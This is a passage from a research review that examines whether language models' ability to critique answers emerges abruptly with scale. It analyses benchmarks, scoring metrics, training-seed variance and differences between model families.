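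Critics with two possible verdicts have the same problem. Suppose a small critic is certain that every response is correct, while a larger one always gives a probability of 50%. If half the responses are correct, the mean squared error of the probability is 0.5 for the small critic and 0.25 for the larger one. The larger critic is less overconfident but still can't tell a good response from a bad one.

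Du and colleagues also object to looking only at the right option. Earlier research had found that the probability models give to the right options on BIG-Bench rises smoothly, which seemed to support the case against emergence. But the probability of the wrong options also rose for most of training, and the two separated only near the end. A critic could likewise raise the probability of "incorrect" from 10% to 40% for both flawed and sound responses, so a useful measure must compare its probabilities for the two.

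Snell and colleagues also found that emergence still appears on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, both multiple-choice tests, when the score is based on probabilities. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that accuracy thresholds can mislead, but reports discontinuous changes in continuous internal measures of small models.

The scores that Du and colleagues plot begin to rise at a certain loss but then climb gradually, which supports a threshold better than a leap. This evidence also weakens claims about a fixed model size, because a smaller model can reach the same loss as a larger one if it trains on more data. The threshold of 2.2 does not carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and the tokenizer.

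Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the dispute over metrics misses the point. Havlík calls an ability emergent when it arises from the interaction of many simple units and can't be derived from the behaviour of any one of them. That may be a reasonable use of the word, but it would make almost everything a language model can do emergent, in small models as well as large ones, so it doesn't help us decide whether critique appears only in large models.

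### One training run for each size

Most charts of ability against model size show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when researchers train the same model many times, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data.

In one study, researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well and a group that failed. Plotted across sizes, one seed could show a sudden jump while another showed a nearly straight line. Even where individual seeds jumped, the share of successful runs mostly grew gradually with size.

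Strict scoring did not create the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also measured the highest loss on any digit of the answer, which changes continuously, and the results still formed clusters. There was also a real threshold, but it came earlier than the jump. Models with one or two layers always failed, and some runs succeeded at three layers, well below the depth at which most runs did. A chart with one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

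Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two small Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and the output layer of each to random values, and continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the text came from MMLU, the models with 0.5 billion parameters split into a group that scored near 0% and a group that scored 25% or more. The models with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around chance or better.

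The gap between those two groups comes mostly from format. Guessing would score 25%, so a model near 0% was not giving valid answers. This limits what the experiment can show about knowledge or reasoning, but it makes the result more relevant to critics, which must also learn to give a readable verdict.

Random variation between training runs could change the size at which a model family first does well on a critique benchmark. Suppose that a training run produces a competent critic 10% of the time at a small size, 30% at a medium size and 80% at a large size. If each family has one model at each size, only the large model will succeed in about half of families. In another 22%, the medium and large models will succeed but the small one will fail. In 13%, a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. A dip such as the one at 32 billion parameters in Qwen2.5's ProcessBench scores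 could arise this way, though differences in training data or tuning could also explain it.

We don't know how much critique ability varies between runs of large models. If it varies as much as long addition does, a jump in one model family, such as the one at PaLM-2-L, is weak evidence of where the next family's jump will come.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Simple extrapolation can't predict an emergent ability, as Wei and colleagues point out, but other methods sometimes can.

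Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a task lowers the threshold for that task, and that more fine-tuning data lowers it further. So a model that scores at chance when it sees only a few examples in its prompt may beat chance after some training on the task. The researchers fine-tuned versions of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of data. They described performance with a line that is flat until the loss falls to a threshold *E* and then rises:

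performance = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

*B* is the score at chance and *A* is the slope after the threshold. The researchers measured how *E* changed with the amount of data, then extended the trend back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to predict the loss at which untuned models would begin to beat chance. They checked this prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

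All four predictions came close to the true thresholds. The next table shows how much more training computation went into the first successful model than into the best model needed for a good prediction.

| Task | Computation ahead |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

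This is useful but short notice. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's predictions, which were made about 1,000 times ahead for abilities its models already had to some degree. In a test on harder material, Snell's team predicted that LLaMA-2 models would begin to solve programming problems in the APPS benchmark at around 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA-2 model has 70 billion.

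The same procedure should work for critique if there are enough labelled responses to train on. It would also help interpret a score at chance. If a little training on critiques lifts a small model well above chance, the model was probably already close to having the ability. But Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out something already in the model or speeds up the learning of something new.

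Another approach is to look for warning signs inside a model while it trains. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 very small models that differed only in their random seed. The ability studied was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. It appeared abruptly in every run, between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

An internal component that attends to the previous token formed a median of 975 steps before the jump. Across the 30 runs, the order in which it formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which induction appeared (rank correlation 0.98). The models' outputs also improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of that improvement did not predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

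The warning sign could also fail. Howe made an artificial language in which attending to the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction. The component then formed in all ten runs of models that could not learn induction, giving ten false alarms. A rule that also required a slight improvement in the outputs gave none. Forecasting critique would require a similar understanding of how the ability works. The experiment is a proof of principle at most, because critique is far more complicated than copying and these models had only two layers.

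### Reading a critic's probabilities instead of its verdicts

Researchers can separate a critic's discrimination from its bias by using the probability it gives to each verdict. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the critic rates a randomly chosen correct response as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A bias that raises every response's probability of being correct by 40 percentage points does not change the AUROC, because AUROC depends only on how the responses are ordered.

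In the signal detection model:

AUROC = Φ(*d*′ ÷ √2)

The four levels of discrimination in the table of accuracies would give AUROCs of 0.53, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92, whatever the critic's bias. The critic with a *d*′ of 1 that scored 53% because of its bias would have the same AUROC, 0.76, as the unbiased critic that scored 69%.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measured self-critique in four pretrained models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters. The entry related to self-critique on Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities is based on this experiment. Each model first answered a question. The researchers then showed it the question and its answer again, with the options "True" and "False", and recorded the probability it assigned to "True". The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, filling in the missing word of a passage, GSM8K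 and HumanEval.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from every other size. Larger models had higher AUROCs as judges, even when they judged their own answers, which are harder to judge than those of smaller models. The link between size and critique therefore does not depend on using a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts. Four sizes are too few to show whether the improvement is smooth.

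One of their results shows bias hiding an ability. With a short standard prompt, the largest model gave noticeably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. But on arithmetic it gave almost every answer more than a 50% chance of being true. If the researchers had recorded only the more probable verdict, the model would have accepted nearly every arithmetic answer and scored close to chance on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

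Adding examples of the task to the prompt mainly improved calibration, which is how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies, and helped AUROC less. In signal detection terms, the examples seem to have changed bias more than discrimination.

The Brier scores in the same study show why the choice of continuous measure matters. On GSM8K and HumanEval, small models got almost every question wrong, so they could get a good Brier score by calling all their answers false. If 2% of a model's answers are right, giving every answer a 2% chance of being right produces an average squared error of about 0.02. If half are right, the best constant estimate produces an error of 0.25. A chart of Brier scores could therefore make self-critique seem to get worse as models get larger.

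When AUROC compares answers to different questions, a critic may score well just by recognising which questions are hard. Kadavath and colleagues trained the largest model to predict from the question alone whether it would usually answer correctly. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia questions and 0.62 on GSM8K, which was not part of its training. A fair test of critique should therefore compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which the pairs that Luo and colleagues collected would allow.

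Models also judged short answers better when shown five of their own attempts at the question. The gain was smaller for GSM8K and HumanEval, where answers are long. Given several short answers, a model can identify the most common one, which is close to re-solving the problem. So a rise in AUROC does not prove that a critic has become better at examining an argument.

The main results of CriticBench (Luo), CriticBench (Lin) and ProcessBench are accuracies and F1 scores, which depend on the critic's bias. Rescoring them might not require the models' probabilities. Luo and colleagues ran each critic eight times, and the ProcessBench results also use eight answers per solution. The share of the eight runs in which a critic rejects a response is a rough estimate of the probability it assigns to an error. A critic that rejects every flawed response three times and every sound one once would accept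 everything by majority vote and score 50%, although its counts separate the two groups perfectly.

However, AUROC would not remove the effect of selecting the questions. When the selection holds the accuracy of a critic that re-solves the questions at 50%, the critic's AUROC would also be 0.5.

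## How far model families agree

In most model families tested, larger models are better critics than smaller ones. The size at which critics first beat chance is much less consistent, differing between families on the same test and between tests within one family.

### Improvement within families

The broadest evidence comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that verdict accuracy rose with model size within four families. Larger critics consistently rejected fewer correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they accepted showed no steady trend and often rose, for instance when DeepSeek models judged answers from models in the same family. Llama 3.1 showed much the same pattern on ProcessBench. A larger critic can therefore be more accurate because it raises fewer false alarms, without finding more flaws.

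Gains from size can be very regular. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models choose the better of two responses, which tests preference more than critique. Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters agreed with the reference choices 63.8%, 66.7% and 70.8% of the time, a gain of about 2.5 points per doubling in size at both steps.

Cao and colleagues also had each model compare the responses on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and calculated how much weight each quality should get. With these weights, the smallest model's agreement rose to 69.5% and the largest model's to 74.3%, narrowing the gap from 7.0 points to 4.8. About a third of the larger model's advantage seems to have come from how it weighed the qualities, and the rest from how well it compared the responses on each one.

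### Where each family starts

The next table shows the model size at which each family meets a minimum standard on each benchmark. Three of the benchmark papers claim that critique ability appears at a particular size: only in the largest PaLM-2 model in CriticBench (Luo), above 13 billion parameters in CriticBench (Lin), and at about 30 billion in *MM-CRITIC*. CriticEval and ProcessBench claim improvement with size but give no threshold, so their rows show where the published scores first meet that standard.

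| Benchmark | Standard | Size at which families pass it |
|---|---|---|
| CriticBench (Luo) | Verdict accuracy clearly above 50% | PaLM-2: only L (size undisclosed). LLaMA, LLaMA-2: no size tested |
| CriticBench (Lin) | F1 above a coin flip's 50.8 | Vicuna: between 13B and 33B. LLaMA-2 chat: between 13B and 70B |
| CriticEval | Better response chosen in both orders more than 25% of the time | Mistral: by 7B. InternLM2: between 7B and 20B. Qwen: between 14B and 72B. Llama-2: no size tested |
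| ProcessBench | F1 clearly above a guesser's best (19 at most) | Qwen2.5: by 7B. Qwen3: between 1.7B and 8B. Qwen2.5-Coder: between 7B and 14B. Qwen2, Qwen2.5-Math, Llama 3, Llama 3.1: between 7B or 8B and 70B or 72B |
| *MM-CRITIC* | Critiques that its developers consider adequate | All models: about 30B |

No single starting size is consistent with all of these rows. On CriticEval, InternLM2 was well above the line at 20 billion parameters, while Llama-2 was still below it at 70 billion. Mistral's early start is less certain, because its 27.9% is only about 1.4 standard errors above 25%. Many of the ranges are also too wide to be informative, since a family with one model at 8 billion parameters and the next at 70 billion could start anywhere in between.

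### The suggested threshold near 30 billion

The *MM-CRITIC* benchmark contains 4,471 responses to more than 500 tasks that combine text and images. The tasks fall into eight categories, including perception, planning, coding and science. Given the right answers, GPT-4o labelled each response and wrote a reference critique. The models being tested as critics then gave a verdict and a written critique, and GPT-4.1 graded the written critique out of 10, with the reference critique set at 8.

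Models under 30 billion parameters generally performed poorly on the benchmark, apart from Gemma-3-27B, and the benchmark paper suggests that critique may need a model of about that size. It also reports steady gains with size within model families. The table gives the results for the open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Verdict accuracy | Critique grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 54.6% | 5.40 |
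| Gemma 3 | 12B | 74.2% | 6.53 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 78.3% | 7.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7B | 77.7% | 4.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 32B | 82.9% | 8.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72B | 83.4% | 6.91 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 11B | 73.4% | 5.16 |
| Pixtral | 12B | 69.5% | 5.30 |
| Pixtral Large | 124B | 83.0% | 7.54 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 76.8% | 5.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 400B | 76.8% | 5.94 |

The verdicts do not support a threshold at 30 billion parameters. Gemma's accuracy rose by 12 points per doubling in size between 4 and 12 billion and by less than 4 points per doubling after that, so its steepest gain came well below the suggested threshold. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was slightly more accurate than Llama 4 Maverick, which has more than 50 times as many parameters.

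The critique grades fit the suggestion better, since Qwen's rose from 4.77 at 7 billion parameters to 8.22 at 32 billion, though they fell at 72 billion. The developers link the drop to critique length, because GPT-4.1 tended to grade longer critiques higher. If they are right, longer critiques may also explain part of the earlier rise.

The order of the model families depends on the task. The benchmark's developers also tested four open models on two further tasks, correcting a response and choosing the better of two. Gemma-3-27B, the only one under 30 billion parameters, scored highest on corrections, with 6.2 against 3.0 to 5.5 for the others. It also beat Qwen2.5-VL-72B at all three levels of difficulty in choosing between responses. Maverick had the least accurate verdicts and the worst corrections of the four, but it was the best at choosing between good and mediocre responses.

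*MM-CRITIC* lists Llama 4 Scout among the models under 30 billion parameters and Llama 4 Maverick among the larger ones. Both use 17 billion parameters per token and have over 100 billion in total, so either count would put them in the same size group.

### One family, several starting points

Qwen3 is the easiest family to compare across tasks because it comes in many sizes. The next table shows results for judging an answer when given the correct one, locating the first error in a mathematical solution (ProcessBench), picking out a research paper's real limitation, and detecting false citations.

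| Task and score | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging with the answer in view (accuracy) | 68% | 84% | 88% | 89% | 90% | – | – |
| Locating the first error (F1) | – | 20.9 | – | 65.9 | 71.6 | – | – |
| Picking the real limitation (accuracy) | 14.8% | – | – | – | – | 36.8% | – |
| Detecting false citations (correlation) | – | – | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.36 |

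The first row comes from Laddha and colleagues, who allowed ten tokens for the verdict. Most of the gain is between the two smallest models. But the accuracies do not show at what model size the family starts to beat chance, because most of the judged answers were probably right. On the GSM8K part, a judge that accepted every answer would have scored 89%.

The test of limitations comes from *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026). Models had to choose which of eight candidate limitations later researchers had pursued. The other seven were false but similar in length, style and level of detail. Guessing would score 12.5%. After screening, 1,421 items remained, so even a score of 14.8% is about 2.6 standard errors above chance.

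Accuracy rose by an estimated 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters (95% confidence interval: 8 to 18 points). The rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.94, meaning only one neighbouring pair among the six models was out of order. Accuracy therefore seems to grow gradually from a low start. However, when the same models had to write a paper's limitations themselves, the larger ones did not do consistently better. Size may therefore affect the ability to recognise a flaw in a list differently from the ability to identify one unprompted.

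Citation checking shows the opposite pattern. In *HALLMARK* (2026), the four Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters flagged nearly everything as false, including about 95% of the genuine citations. The table reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect verdicts. All four models scored below 0.1, while Qwen3-235B scored 0.36.

This jump remains after correcting for bias. *d*′, calculated with the simple formula from signal detection theory, was between 0.3 and 0.4 for the four smaller models and about 1.0 for the largest. F1 barely reflects the change, rising only from 0.70 to 0.74, because flagging every citation would already score 0.70.

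But Qwen3-235B uses fewer parameters per token than the 32-billion-parameter model, and it was not one of the four models the researchers tested under matched conditions. The citation results are still the clearest case in Qwen3 of flat scores followed by a large rise, and the rise comes at many times the size at which the family began to locate mathematical errors well.

### Parameters or training computation

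Some of the disagreement between families comes from using parameters as the measure of size. A common estimate of training computation is:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the network. Meta trained every size of LLaMA-2 on about 2 trillion tokens:

LLaMA-2-7B: 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²² operations

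LLaMA-2-70B: 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

Within this family, models rank in the same order by parameter count as by training computation, but this doesn't hold across families. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. This model is close to LLaMA-2-7B in parameters but to LLaMA-2-70B in training computation.

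Closed models do not help locate a threshold on either measure. *MM-CRITIC* plots their accuracy against size, but all their sizes are estimates.

Neither measure accounts for tuning, which can change how willing a model is to criticise. Lu and colleagues found that tuned Qwen models solved problems much better than their pretrained versions but accepted more of their own wrong answers. The tuned models were also more useful as critics of other families' answers. Training aimed at critique can also outweigh a large difference in size. *DeepCritic* (2025) used about 4,500 examples to raise the F1 score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 34.1 to 54.1. Such training may still not be enough for the smallest models. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), a specially trained judge with 0.8 billion parameters stayed near chance, while increasing the size from 4 to 9 billion parameters added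 at most three points.

### Self-improvement and training computation

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, used computation as their axis and studied pretrained models only, to avoid the effects of tuning. Each model answered every GSM8K question 128 times and then judged its own answers. The researchers kept the answers that it rated highly and measured how much more often these were right. They divided this gain by the largest gain possible:

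relative gap = (share right among kept answers − share right among all answers) ÷ (1 − share right among all answers)

A model that goes from 50% to 60% and one that goes from 90% to 92% both have a relative gap of 20%, because each removes a fifth of its errors. For the table, models rated their answers from 1 to 10, with an explanation, and the researchers kept answers rated 8 or more. The table gives the average over all questions.

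| Family | Parameters (billions) | Relative gap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 | 0.5, 1.8, 4, 7, 14, 32, 72 | −0.1, 3.1, 6.9, 5.5, 8.0, 8.4, 15.0 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.5, 1.5, 7, 72 | 1.6, 10.0, 13.7, 14.3 |
| Llama-2 | 7, 13, 70 | 0.4, 1.8, 12.2 |
| Llama-3 | 8, 70 | 6.2, 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8, 70 | 7.0, 12.7 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6, 9, 34 | 6.6, 14.3, 16.7 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap grows steadily with computation, and conjecture that it rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. The gap grows in all six families, apart from one small reversal in Qwen-1.5. The slopes differ between families, as the researchers expected. Ten times as much computation added 12 points in Llama-2, while nearly nine times as much added 7 in Llama-3.

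Model families can also differ when they use similar amounts of computation. Llama-3-8B and LLaMA-2-70B used similar amounts and solved similar shares of the questions (46% and 48%), but Llama-3-8B had only half the relative gap of LLaMA-2-70B. When the models instead gave a probability that each answer was correct, and the researchers kept the top fifth, both models had a relative gap of about 9.5%. Results from that method also varied widely within a family. Qwen-1.5 scored 15.8% at 7 billion parameters, −15.5% at 14 billion and 18.7% at 72 billion.

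The relative gap has a further weakness, because it can rise when only the answers improve. Suppose that a share *p* of a model's answers to a question are right, and that it keeps a share *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones. Then:

relative gap = *p*(*a* − *b*) ÷ [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

If the model keeps 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones regardless of its accuracy, the relative gap is about 3% when a tenth of its answers are right and 12.5% when half are. The relative gap rose similarly in Llama-2, whose accuracy went from 12% to 48%.

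Song and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem by holding the answers fixed and changing only the model that judged them. In both Llama-2 and Qwen-2, judges trained with more computation produced larger gains, so better answers cannot explain the whole trend.

They also report that very small models can't improve themselves in this way, naming LLaMA-2-7B and the smallest Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2 models. Their detailed results support this only for Qwen-1.5. LLaMA-2-7B had a gain of zero or slightly more under all eight versions of the test, and the Qwen-2 model had a positive gain under seven of them.

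A much sharper pattern appeared on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. Qwen-2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. But size alone does not explain which models gained. Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B have the same number of parameters and both solved under 2% of the puzzles, yet filtering lowered Llama-3-70B's score by 0.8 points and raised Llama-3.1-70B's by 5.5. On trivia questions, no model in any family gained as much as one point.

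### Comparing families by general ability

Another approach predicts performance without using model size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) assumes that families differ only in how efficiently they turn computation into general ability. It measures that ability from standard benchmark scores and uses one curve for all families to predict performance on harder tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), this method draws on 77 models and predicts scores better than parameter count or computation does, including for some abilities that Wei and colleagues listed as emergent.

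Song and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this test for self-critique. Across the 21 models in the table above, the relative gap correlates at about 0.71 with the logarithm of the parameter count and 0.90 with accuracy on GSM8K. Some of the second correlation is built in, since the relative gap rises with accuracy even when the judging stays the same. The correlation with accuracy may still help explain why self-critique starts at different sizes in different families, if those families reach the same level of general ability at different sizes.

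The comparison of solving and critiquing by Zhou and colleagues avoids that flaw by using balanced accuracy. It pools models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, plus GPT-4o. Across these models, the relationship between the two abilities was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty, with a correlation above 0.9. The correlation was below 0.85 on easy and hard problems, and there was almost no relationship on hard questions in natural-language reasoning. A single curve for all families therefore seems realistic only for some tasks.

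Other evidence suggests that critique can depend much less on the ability to solve problems. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, other weak solvers besides GPT-3.5 Turbo also gave verdicts that mostly agreed with those of GPT-5.4. Across eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, but agreement with GPT-5.4 ranged only from 88% to 96%. The same doubt about unbalanced verdicts applies to all eight.

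Families could also seem to disagree while following the same curve, if their model sizes cover different parts of it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models an AI overseer's skill as flat while it can't do the task, then rising in a straight line, then flat again once it has mastered the task. A family whose sizes all fall on one flat part would show no benefit from scale, while a family that spans the rise would show a large one.

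### Which families researchers test

Much of the recent evidence comes from Qwen models. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) used Qwen3 because its models are openly available, range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and were pretrained consistently. This is a sensible choice for a single study, but when many studies make it, their agreement is weak evidence about other families.

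Leaving out model families can also distort the evidence. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested how stable judges' decisions are when the prompt is reworded, and found no consistent benefit from size in Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The paper openly reports that a planned second family, OpenAI's gpt-oss models, was left out because the free service the researchers relied on was too slow. If researchers left out families because the results were dull, readers would have no way of knowing. Suppose random variation gives each family a 20% chance of showing an apparent jump. Among five families, the chance that at least one shows a jump is 67%, and a paper about that family alone would look like good evidence for emergence. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by also reporting their flat LLaMA results.

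Before collecting any data for *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) predicted that performance would jump by at least 40 percentage points between two neighbouring model sizes in the range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The main measure was how often a model kept asking for missing evidence and withheld its conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter model did so in 11 of 15 cases, the 14-billion one in none and the 32-billion one in five, so the largest change between neighbouring sizes was a drop.

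Three other tasks were closer to critique. In one, a company claimed that its users were extremely satisfied, based on a survey that only 0.32% of them had answered. Across all models and prompts, only 7 of 300 responses made the kind of check required for the strictest grade. But the grading missed some good critiques. The 14-billion-parameter model rightly objected that a study of 200 successful startups should have included failed ones, but didn't earn that grade. Yin's prediction clearly failed for requests for evidence, but scores this close to zero can't show whether the larger models were better at finding flaws.
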